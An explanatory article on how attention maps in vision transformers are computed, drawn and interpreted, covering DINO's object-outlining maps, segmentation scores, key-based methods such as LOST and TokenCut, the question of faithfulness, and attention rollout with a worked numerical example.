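# Reading attention maps in vision transformers

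## How an attention map is computed and drawn

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers and updates these vectors layer by layer. In every layer, the vectors exchange information through an operation called attention, which gives each pair of vectors a weight. An attention map is a heatmap of some of these weights, laid over the image, and people often read its bright areas as the parts the model "looks at". The maps take little extra computation because the model already computes the weights, and maps from one model, DINO, trace the outlines of objects closely. It is harder to tell whether a map also shows what the model's answer depends on.

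Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) designed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, with as few changes as they could. The example here is ViT-Base, the smallest of their three models, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

### From image to tokens

An image of height $H$ and width $W$ contains $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A colour image 224 pixels on each side, split into 16-pixel patches, therefore has 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear projection maps these values to a vector, which in ViT-Base also has 768 numbers. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The result is a patch token, which keeps the same position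 in the sequence through all the layers while its contents change.

The model places one more token, the [CLS] token (for "class"), in front of the 196 patch tokens, which makes the full sequence 197 tokens long. The [CLS] token belongs to no part of the image and starts out identical for every image. Its state after the last layer usually represents the whole image, and a classifier takes that state as input.

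### One attention head

Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, 12 per layer in ViT-Base. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the query as a question, the key as a measure of a token's relevance to that question, and the value as the information a token sends in response.

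To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$, divides by the square root of the vector length $d$, and applies a softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=0}^{196} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, often described as how strongly $i$ "attends to" $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, large products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and slow learning.

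The softmax makes all weights positive and makes each token's 197 weights sum to 1, even for a photograph of a blank wall. An even spread would give every token about 0.005. One patch can gain weight only if others lose it, as Dallain and colleagues point out, so an attention weight is always relative.

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

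$$o_i = \sum_{j=0}^{196} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

An attention map shows the $A_{ij}$ and leaves out the $v_j$.

The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by one more learned matrix. It adds the result to the token's previous state. This addition is the residual connection, and because of it a token carries its earlier state forward even if attention contributes little. A small feed-forward network (MLP) follows, which processes each token separately, and a second residual connection adds its output as well. If $z$ stands for the tokens that enter a layer, the whole layer is

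$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\mathrm{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

where MSA is the attention of all heads together and LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's numbers to a standard scale.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, and it does so in every layer. A patch token that reaches layer 12 has already been through eleven layers of mixing with other tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads spread their attention over most of the image even in the lowest layers. A late patch token can therefore carry information from far outside its own square, although the map still shows the token's attention weight on that square.

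### From the [CLS] row to a picture

For one image, each head produces a table of 197 × 197 weights, with one row for each token that receives information. The row of the [CLS] token contains the weights with which that token collects information from all the others, and this row becomes the picture. Many later maps follow the drawing script for DINO, a vision transformer that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained without labels. The script, Facebook's *visualize attention*, works as follows:

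1. Run the image through the model and take the attention weights of the last layer.
2. In each head, keep only the [CLS] row.
3. Drop the first entry, the weight of [CLS] on itself.
4. Arrange the remaining weights in the grid of the patches, which for the example image means 196 weights in 14 rows of 14.
5. Enlarge each cell to the size of a patch, so that the grid covers the image again.
6. Colour the cells by weight and save one picture per head.

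Dropping the first entry leaves weights that sum to 1 minus the [CLS] token's weight on itself, and the colouring does not show that sum. A head that draws 90 percent of its input from the [CLS] token's own value vector can therefore produce the same picture as one that draws 10 percent from it.

### Choices that change the picture

ViT-Base has 144 heads, so a single image yields 144 [CLS] maps. Most authors take their maps from the last layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that heads in the lower layers vary greatly in how far across the image they attend, with some attending mostly near the query patch and others attending widely, whereas most heads in the second half of the network attend widely. For their own published maps, they combined all layers with attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices together.

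Heads within a layer differ too. Caron and colleagues drew the last-layer heads of a DINO model in separate colours and found that they attended to different objects or parts of objects. Some authors merge the heads into one map, and the result depends on the rule they use. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.12 in one head and almost nothing in the other eleven. Dallain and colleagues take the maximum over heads, which keeps the 0.12. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the average, which lowers it to about 0.01. Picking a head by hand is more selective. Caron and colleagues showed the best head of each model when comparing object masks from two models.

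The person drawing the map also chooses which row to use. Any patch token can take the place of [CLS], and the map then shows where that patch's token gets its information. Some architectures, such as Swin, have no [CLS] token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged over all rows for these. The result is also called an attention map, but it shows the attention each token receives from the whole image, rather than where a single token gets its information.

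The detail in an attention map depends on the patch size and the image resolution. Reducing the patch size from 16 pixels to 8 increases the sequence for a 224-pixel image from 197 tokens to 785. For their illustrations, Caron and colleagues used 8-pixel patches on 480-pixel images, which produced 3,601 tokens and a 60 × 60 grid. To save computation, Dallain and colleagues shrank the input to as little as 96 pixels, which gave a 6 × 6 grid that they stretched back to 14 × 14. These settings account for much of the difference between a crisp published map and a blocky home-made one.

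Enlarging an attention map can make it look smoother, but it adds no information. Facebook's script repeats each weight over its whole patch, so the squares stay visible. Eqxvision's *ViT* tutorial uses cubic interpolation on the same kind of [CLS] row, which blurs the squares into blobs and hides how coarse the grid was.

A threshold turns the map into a mask. The DINO script can keep the brightest patches that together hold a chosen share of the attention weight on patches, which Caron and colleagues set at 60 percent. This mask always covers some patches, even when the map is completely even. On the 14 × 14 grid, it would then include about 118 of the 196 patches, selected only by rounding or sorting order.

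*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a worked example for the Keras software library, overlays each head's map on the photograph at partial transparency. Neither its code nor Facebook's fixes the limits of the colour scale, so the plotting software scales each map's colours from that map's lowest weight to its highest. Equal brightness in two maps therefore need not mean equal weight. If one patch has a much larger weight than the rest, all the others look dark, which is how artifacts, bright spots that don't match image content, can ruin a map.

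### Attention maps and feature-norm maps

A feature-norm map looks much like an attention map and often appears beside it, but it shows the length (L2 norm) of each patch token after the last layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues, who separated the terms for the two maps because earlier work had blurred them, measure this length just before the model's final layer normalisation. They call the picture a "feature map", but other papers also use that name for other things. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023), for example, includes attention maps and maps of token norms, but uses "feature maps" for pictures of the first principal component, the direction along which the output features vary most.

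The last layer computes each head's attention weights for pairs of tokens, using the tokens that enter the layer, whereas a feature norm is the length of a single token's vector as it leaves the layer. Layer normalisation also evens out the vectors' lengths before the head computes its keys, so a long vector doesn't automatically attract attention. An attention map and a feature-norm map can therefore disagree. Baxevanakis and colleagues found the two maps nearly identical in the giant version of DINOv2, DINO's successor, but in the large version they found images with a glaring spot in the attention map and a much cleaner feature-norm map. They would call the token behind such a spot a high-attention token and reserve "high-norm token" for one whose vector is far longer than the others.

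There is another reason to distinguish attention maps from feature-norm maps. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, note that most vision transformer classifiers use only the [CLS] token from the last layer's output. The patch tokens in that output therefore affect neither the prediction nor the training. A feature-norm map of these tokens shows vectors that the model discards, whereas the attention map shows weights that it used.

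Schaffer and colleagues study another heatmap, made by applying the classifier to each patch token as if it were [CLS] and plotting the score for the correct class. In the standard ViT-Base model, the object's patches had a higher average score than the background patches in 98.4 percent of images. In a model of the same size from CLIP, a family trained to match images with captions, the figure was only 2.0 percent. Because heatmaps on the same grid can show very different things, a caption should state which quantity the heatmap plots.

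### Three questions a reader may bring to a map

To check whether an attention map shows where an object is, a reader can compare it with an outline of the object that a person drew. This comparison does not use the model's prediction.

An attention map can also show which tokens a layer reads from. For one head in one layer, the map shows the exact attention weights the model used, but it leaves out the value vectors that the head multiplies by those weights. Suppose [CLS] gives one patch a weight of 0.3 and another 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 1 and 5. The first patch adds a vector of length 0.3 to the output, while the second adds one of length 0.5 despite looking dimmer on the map. Value vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel.

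Finding out what the final output depends on means considering the whole model, including the earlier layers, the residual connections and the classifier. Researchers have to either change something, for instance by removing patches, and see whether the prediction changes, or split the output into the contributions of its parts. For example, if a classifier recognises boats mostly by the water around them, its last-layer attention map could still outline the boat, provided earlier layers had already copied information about the water into the boat's patch tokens.

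Roy Gosthipaty and Paul correctly state that a weight measures how important a key is to a query, but then conclude that "the weights determine which part of the image is important", which is a different claim. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) more carefully treats attention heatmaps as descriptions of how further training reshapes CLIP's image encoder, not as causal explanations of the encoder's decisions.

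*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an interpretation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it reflects what changes the model's output. A map that neatly covers the object is plausible but may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made labels, because both measure agreement with what people think the model *should* use. By that standard, a close match with hand-drawn outlines is not evidence that a map is faithful, and a map that highlights an odd patch of background may be accurate.

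The dispute over whether attention explains predictions began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what one means by explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which can be tested by erasure. If the map is right, erasing the parts it marks as most relevant should change the decision, and erasing the least relevant should not. The test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they decline to endorse. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", removing one changes little, though the model may have used both. They also expect no method to be faithful everywhere,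 and instead ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input. There is no settled way to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

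## Why DINO's attention maps outline objects

The best-known attention maps come from DINO (self-distillation with no labels), which Caron and colleagues trained on the images in ImageNet, a large classification dataset. Although the training objective doesn't involve object boundaries, DINO's last-layer [CLS] maps follow them far more closely than those from the same architecture trained to classify.

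### How DINO trains

In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a finished teacher network. DINO has no finished teacher. Its two networks share an architecture and start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights $\theta_t$ then follow the student's weights $\theta_s$ as a slow moving average:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_s$$

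The factor $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. A teacher built this way is called a momentum teacher. Caron and colleagues found that it outperformed the student throughout training, so the student always had a better network to imitate.

For each photo, the training program cuts two large "global" crops and several small "local" ones. A global crop typically covers more than half of the photo and measures 224 by 224 pixels, while a local crop covers less than half and measures 96 by 96. Random changes in colour and blur make the crops differ further. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the two global ones.

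For every crop, a small extra network called the projection head turns the final [CLS] state into 65,536 scores, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The outputs work like categories that nobody has defined. The student's task is to give the same probabilities for one crop as the teacher gives for another, and the loss measures the mismatch by cross-entropy:

$$\sum_{x \in \{x_1^g,\, x_2^g\}} \;\; \sum_{x' \in V,\; x' \neq x} H\big(P_t(x), P_s(x')\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k$$

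Here $V$ is the set of all crops, $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$ are the global ones, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. With two global and ten local crops, the sum has 22 terms. The gradient updates only the student. The loss uses only the [CLS] token, so the patch tokens are trained only through what they contribute to [CLS].

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, which is called collapse. DINO guards against this with two adjustments to the teacher's scores. Centering subtracts a running average of the scores, which stops a single category from dominating but pushes the output towards an even spread. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number (0.04 at first, later 0.07, against 0.1 for the student) before the softmax, which has the opposite effect. When Caron and colleagues left out either one, training collapsed. Training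 also failed when they made the teacher a plain copy of the student instead of a moving average of the student's weights, and accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell to 0.1 percent, which is chance level.

### Measuring the outlines

To put a number on the resemblance between maps and objects, Caron and colleagues turned last-layer [CLS] maps into masks that held 60 percent of the attention. They compared these masks with human-made object masks for the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a standard segmentation dataset. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two masks share by the area that they cover together:

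$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a map's mask covers 40 patches and the object covers 50, with 30 in common, their union is 60 patches and their similarity is 30/60, or 50 on the 100-point scale used here. The models were two versions of ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 21 million parameters and six heads per layer.

| Model | Random weights | Supervised | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
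| ViT-S/16 (16-pixel patches) | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S/8 (8-pixel patches) | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

A score of 22 is weak evidence that a mask has found the object, because a mask that ignores the image can score nearly as high. If an object fills 20 percent of the picture and a mask covers a random 60 percent, they overlap on 12 percent and together cover 68 percent, which gives a score of about 18 (12/68). The supervised ViT-S/8 scores barely higher than the same model untrained.

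The test can also give a higher score to a map that puts less of its weight on the object. A map with all its weight spread evenly over the object would score only 60, because the threshold would discard two fifths of the object. A map with exactly 60 percent of its weight on the object and the rest spread thinly over the background could score 100. The score therefore depends on how the weight is distributed, and the best threshold depends on the model. It is also unclear which threshold produced the published scores. The main text of the DINO paper gives 60 percent, but an appendix gives 80 percent for the same three ViT-S/16 scores.

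Caron and colleagues also write that their example masks show "the best head for both models", but they don't explain how they chose it or whether the scores in the table follow the same rule. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, by Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, includes a test modelled on DINO's, and its published code shows one way to choose a head. The script *evaluate_segmentation.py* compares every head's mask with each labelled object and keeps the highest Jaccard score. The chosen head can therefore change from one object to the next, and choosing it requires the human-made mask. Naseer and colleagues also chose a threshold of 90 percent because it gave the best segmentation on PASCAL VOC12.

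Taking the maximum over six heads can only raise a score. It would also raise the scores of the random and supervised models, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 18.6-point gap between DINO and the supervised ViT-S/16, although it helps a model more if its heads differ more. If the table used this rule, DINO's 45.9 is the score for the best of six maps, and someone who picks one head at random should expect a lower score.

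Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) ran a related test in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* that lets us estimate how much worse. They drew a box around the largest connected region in each head's mask, keeping the 60 percent of patches with the most attention rather than 60 percent of the attention. Their measure, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the box has an IoU above 0.5 with a labelled object's box. On the older PASCAL VOC07 images, DINO's six last-layer heads scored between 21.6 and 45.8, with an average of about 33. But a good head can be chosen without labels. When they chose, for each image, the box that agreed best with the other five, they reached 46.1.

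### Do the small crops explain it?

Caron and colleagues write that DINO's cropping scheme encourages "local-to-global" correspondences, which might explain why the attention maps outline objects. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a small crop may contain only an ear, but the student has to match the teacher's output for a crop that contains most of the dog. Grass is a poor clue to that output because it appears in thousands of other photographs, whereas the dog is distinctive and some part of it appears in most crops. A [CLS] token that collects information from the dog's patches would then achieve a lower loss.

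Contrary to part of this account, small crops do little for DINO's outlines, though they improve its features. When Caron and colleagues trained DINO with only the two global crops, the Jaccard score fell slightly, from 45.9 to 45.1. Feature quality fell much more, with accuracy dropping from 72.8 to 67.9 percent in a nearest-neighbour test, which labels an image by the most similar training images.

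Other self-supervised methods did just as well on the same test. MoCo-v2, which trains a network to tell images apart, scored 46.3. BYOL, which matches a momentum teacher as DINO does, scored 47.8, and SwAV, which has no momentum teacher, scored 46.8. So neither the momentum teacher nor DINO's particular loss can be essential.

All these methods still match different views of one photograph, so a weaker version of the account could still hold, in which matching any two random crops is enough. *Teaching Matters* (2022) suggests that even this matching isn't necessary. It applied the 60 percent threshold to every layer of several vision transformers and compared the resulting masks with object outlines from another dataset, PartImageNet. The masks from MAE and BEiT overlapped the outlines to a degree comparable to DINO's, although these two models learn by filling in hidden parts of an image,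 not by matching crops.

All of these comparisons used the same kind of training photograph. ImageNet pictures usually show one main object, and the explanation about the dog depends on that. Finding out whether DINO would outline objects equally well after training on cluttered street scenes would require a separate experiment.

### Objects in the patch features

Caron and colleagues also ran a video test that uses no attention maps, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about them. The test follows objects through a video by matching each patch token DINO outputs for a frame to its nearest neighbours in the previous frame, with no training for the task. On the DAVIS-2017 benchmark, which averages a score for the object's region and one for its contour, DINO's ViT-S/8 reached 69.9, a supervised ViT-S/8 reached 66.0, and STM, a system trained with supervision for this task, reached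 81.8.

DINO and the supervised model are only 3.9 points apart on the video task, whereas their [CLS] masks were 21 points apart. The supervised model's patch tokens evidently keep much of the scene's layout, even though its last-layer [CLS] map shows little of it. Moving from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches raised the video score of DINO's ViT-S by 8.1 points but slightly lowered its Jaccard score.

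Siméoni and colleagues made more direct use of the patches with LOST, a method that finds one object per image without any labels. It is easy to mistake LOST for a way of reading attention maps. In fact it uses only the key vectors of the last layer, joined together across heads, and ignores the [CLS] token. It works in five steps:

1. Take the dot product of every patch's key with every other patch's key, and count two patches as similar if the result is zero or more.
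2. Count how many similar patches each patch has, and choose the patch with the fewest as the seed.
3. Among the 100 patches with the lowest counts, keep those similar to the seed as additional seeds.
4. Mark every patch in the image whose dot products with all the seeds add up to zero or more.
5. Keep the connected region that contains the first seed, and draw a box around it.

The second step assumes that patches of an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less of the picture than the background. If so, a patch that resembles few others probably belongs to the object. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge that the seed can land in the background when an object fills most of the frame. LOST also can't separate overlapping objects of the same kind.

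LOST, which compares key vectors with one another, scored 61.9 CorLoc on PASCAL VOC07, against 45.8 for the best single attention head. With values instead of keys, its score fell to 50.5, and with queries it fell to 30.8. Siméoni and colleagues also tried the products of queries and keys, from which the model computes its attention weights, and again got 30.8. The clearest object signal in DINO's last layer is thus in the similarity between keys, which an attention map doesn't show.

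Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, replaced the seeds with a calculation over all patches at once. Their method, TokenCut, connects every pair of patches and makes the connection strong if the cosine similarity of their features is at least 0.2, and otherwise almost zero. It then looks for a way to split the patches into two groups with weak connections between them, relative to each group's connections overall. An approximate solution comes from the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue in

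$$(D - E)\,y = \lambda D\,y$$

where $E$ holds the connection strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each patch's total. TokenCut splits the patches at the average value of $y$, takes the group with the largest absolute value as the foreground and keeps one connected region. It scored 68.8 on VOC07.

Wang and colleagues say TokenCut uses "the attention scores of all the nodes", and they call the picture of the eigenvector an attention map. But according to their implementation section, the method uses the keys of the last layer. It also works without DINO, scoring 66.2 with keys from MoCo-v3, another self-supervised model.

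Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) extended the search to the rest of the network in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They compared patches by their queries, keys and values in every head of every layer, averaged the three similarity maps and sorted the heads into clusters. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer usually fell outside the cluster that located objects, while many heads in layers 8 to 10 fell inside it. Using this cluster in TokenCut raised CorLoc by 3.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the benchmark. The result supports the idea that object information is spread over several layers. It is weaker evidence of where that information is most concentrated, because the researchers defined the object cluster as the one with the most last-layer heads.

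They also offer a reason for the stray bright spots in DINO's [CLS] maps. The [CLS] token has to summarise the whole image, including texture and context, so collecting information from outside the object can help. They see the grouping of patches as a by-product of making a good summary, since patches of one object come to exchange information with each other. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) found that DINO's last-layer heads tended to pick out the foreground even when the map started from a background patch, which fits the idea that the object stands out for the whole layer and not just for [CLS].

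### Is self-supervision the cause?

Caron and colleagues presented the outlines as a property that emerges with self-supervision and much less clearly with labels. LOST seemed to confirm this, with a CorLoc of 61.9 on keys from DINO and 16.9 on keys from DeiT, a supervised model. But DINO and DeiT differ in more than the use of labels, and Siméoni and colleagues left open whether the loss or DINO's more aggressive image distortions made the difference. Self-supervision also doesn't guarantee clear outlines, since LOST later did poorly on DINOv2 until that model's developers added register tokens.

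How well an attention map outlines objects also depends on the layer. *Teaching Matters* compared models layer by layer and found that the late maps of a supervised model and of CLIP overlapped objects much less than those of self-supervised models, but that their early and middle layers came closer. For CLIP, averaging the maps of all patch tokens instead of using the [CLS] row greatly improved the overlap in the final layer. A last-layer [CLS] map can therefore understate how well a model separates objects from background.

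Some of the gap between supervised and self-supervised maps may also come from artifacts, a few very bright patches, rather than from a failure to represent the object. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compared object masks from the attention maps of DeiT III (supervised), CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv2 with registers. The two DINOv2 models did best. Artifacts badly damaged the maps of DeiT III and CLIP, whereas DINOv2 had only one patch that looked like an artifact and otherwise produced a meaningful mask.

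Several groups have obtained better maps from supervised models without changing the labels. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) found that ordinary training leaves vision transformers in very sharp minima, where a small change to the weights makes the loss much worse. They switched to an optimiser that favours flatter minima, and in their example pictures the supervised maps then followed objects more closely. Example pictures are weaker evidence than an overlap score, but this method changes neither the labels nor the architecture.

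*Keep It SimPool* (2023) replaced the network's final pooling step, which forms the image representation, with a simple attention-based one called SimPool, and trained models both with and without labels. SimPool's attention maps followed object boundaries in both cases, and the supervised maps were at least as good as the self-supervised ones. The comparison with the baseline is inexact because the baseline maps come from the [CLS] token and are averaged over heads. Still, the results show that a network trained on labels can contain a clean outline that the standard [CLS] map does not reveal.

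Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) changed the architecture in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*. They derived each layer of their model, CRATE, from an explicit mathematical goal of compressing the tokens towards a few simple subspaces while keeping them sparse and distinct. In the resulting attention operation, a single matrix replaces the query, key and value matrices. They trained CRATE and an ordinary vision transformer on classification with the same data, number of iterations and optimiser. They then scored masks from the [CLS] attention maps on PASCAL VOC12 by mean IoU.

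| Model | Training | Small, 8-pixel patches | Base, 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | Supervised | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| CRATE | Supervised | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary vision transformer | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

At the small size, the new architecture closed about three quarters of the gap to DINO without any self-supervision. Yu and colleagues regard the shared matrix as crucial. This fits the LOST experiments fairly well, because a head with a single matrix compares vectors of the same kind, much as LOST compares keys with keys. Such scores also depend strongly on the procedure. On the same dataset, DINO's ViT-S/8 scored 27.0 in this table and 44.7 in the original paper.

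*Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022) trained for the outline directly by adding a loss term that acts on the spatial arrangement of the attention map. The added term raised the Jaccard scores of both DINO and MoCo-v3, though the visible change in DINO's maps was subtle.

These results show that self-supervision is a dependable way to get object-shaped [CLS] maps from a standard vision transformer, but not the only way. Standard supervised training is the exception in not producing such maps, and researchers can correct this by changing the optimiser, the pooling or the architecture. No experiment has yet isolated a single mechanism that explains why all these methods work.

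Outlines don't necessarily improve with more self-supervised training. In DINOv3, a much larger successor to DINO, patch-level features deteriorated during long training runs until its developers added a corrective step called Gram anchoring. *Growing to See* (2026) examined attention in models trained by DINOv3's method. In the ordinary version, attention was most local, and varied most with the query patch, around layer 11. Models that grew during training went through this phase much earlier, around layers 3 to 6, and then their attention spread more widely. By the final layer, the [CLS] token gave most of its attention to patches and little to itself. A last-layer map of such a model therefore shows most of the [CLS] token's attention, but these measurements describe how widely attention spreads, not whether it falls on objects.

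### Overlap with an object is not dependence on it

A high score on the 60 percent test shows that an attention map is plausible, but it is no evidence that the map is faithful. A map can cover the dog in an image without showing that the model used that region to recognise the dog.

A model can classify images accurately even when its attention maps outline objects poorly. In the experiments of Caron and colleagues, a supervised ViT-S classified 79.8 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 77.0 percent for a linear classifier on DINO's features. Yet the masks made from the supervised model's attention maps were only about five points better than those from a random network. The supervised model's predictions may well still depend on the object, through its earlier layers.

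It is just as easy to make the reverse error with DINO and assume that a classifier relies on the object the attention map outlines. Suppose two people attach classifiers to the same frozen DINO model, one to name a dog's breed and the other to tell whether a photograph was taken indoors. The attention map for a given photograph is the same for both, because the model computes it before either classifier runs. If the map outlines the dog, it has the same Jaccard score in both cases, although the second classifier may rely mostly on the carpet.

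## Attention rollout: combining maps across layers

By the last layer, each patch token contains information from many other patches, so an attention weight on that token applies to more than its own patch's pixels. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by tracing the weights back through all the layers to the input.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) developed attention rollout for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. In a small transformer they trained on text, attention patterns differed between words only in the first couple of layers. In higher layers, the weights were close to uniform, which they attributed to tokens having come to carry similar information.

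### The calculation

For one image, rollout takes four steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into a single matrix $A$.
2. Replace $A$ with $\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply these matrices from the first layer to the last, placing each new one on the left:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

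4. Take the [CLS] row of $R$, drop its first entry and draw the rest as a map.

The second step represents the residual connection, which Abnar and Zuidema write as $z + Az = (A + I)z$. Halving $A + I$ makes each row sum to 1 again. This treats half of each token's new content as coming from its own earlier state and half as coming through attention.

Information from a patch can reach [CLS] through any sequence of intermediate tokens, one per layer. The third step of rollout multiplies the weights along each of these paths and adds up the results. In ViT-Base, about $10^{25}$ paths lead from one patch to the final [CLS] token, but 11 matrix multiplications are enough to compute the sum.

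### A worked example

Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: [CLS] and the patch tokens p1 and p2. With rows and columns in that order, the attention matrix of layer 1 and the [CLS] row of layer 2 are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a^{(2)}_{\mathrm{CLS}} = (0.2,\; 0.2,\; 0.6)$$

A map of the last layer alone would give p2 three times the weight of p1. For rollout, halve every weight and add 0.5 to each token's weight on itself:

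$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{a}^{(2)}_{\mathrm{CLS}} = (0.6,\; 0.1,\; 0.3)$$

Then use the three numbers on the right to weight the three rows on the left:

- [CLS]: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.40
- p1: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.33
- p2: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.27

The order of the patches has reversed. Of p1's total, 0.18 (more than half) comes from information that [CLS] received in layer 1 and kept through the residual connection. Another 0.09 comes through p2, whose token had taken in information from p1 before [CLS] attended to it. In the last-layer map, that part counts toward p2.

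### Attention flow and the tests on text

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. For each input token, an algorithm finds the maximum flow between it and the final [CLS] token. In the worked example, the three paths to p1 can carry 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7, while p2 gets 0.5 and [CLS] gets 0.8. These numbers don't sum to 1 because the algorithm computes each token's maximum separately.

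Flow requires much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of $d n^2$ operations and flow $d^2 n^4$. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, a 2020 paper on a competing method, left flow out of its experiments for this reason, and nearly all later work on images uses rollout.

Their main test used a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key", not "cabinets". To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. They also used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. The table shows the average rank correlation of each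 kind of map with these two measures over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| [CLS] map | Replacing words | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer only | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention, last layer only | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow, all six layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout matches the effect of replacing words far better than last-layer attention does, but the plain first-layer map does almost as well as rollout on both measures. Tokens haven't mixed yet in the first layer, so a weight on a position is a weight on that word. The result supports Abnar and Zuidema's diagnosis of the problem, but is weaker evidence that combining all the layers is the best solution.

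The advantage also nearly disappeared in a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compact language model trained further to classify the sentiment of sentences, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adds that they compared rollout only with raw attention, not with any established method of assigning relevance.

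### From words to patches

Dosovitskiy and colleagues extended rollout to images using ViT-L/16, the middle of their three model sizes. They concluded from the resulting maps that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification". Their evidence was a set of example images, and they did not test whether the highlighted regions affected the predictions.

Their short description of the recipe mentions averaging the heads and multiplying the matrices but omits adding the identity matrix. The public implementation by Roy Gosthipaty and Paul includes that step. The code then divides the [CLS] row by its largest patch weight, enlarges the result and multiplies the photograph by it, so that regions with low weights turn dark. In the worked example, p1 would get full brightness and p2 would get 82 percent, while the 0.40 that stayed with [CLS] would not be shown.

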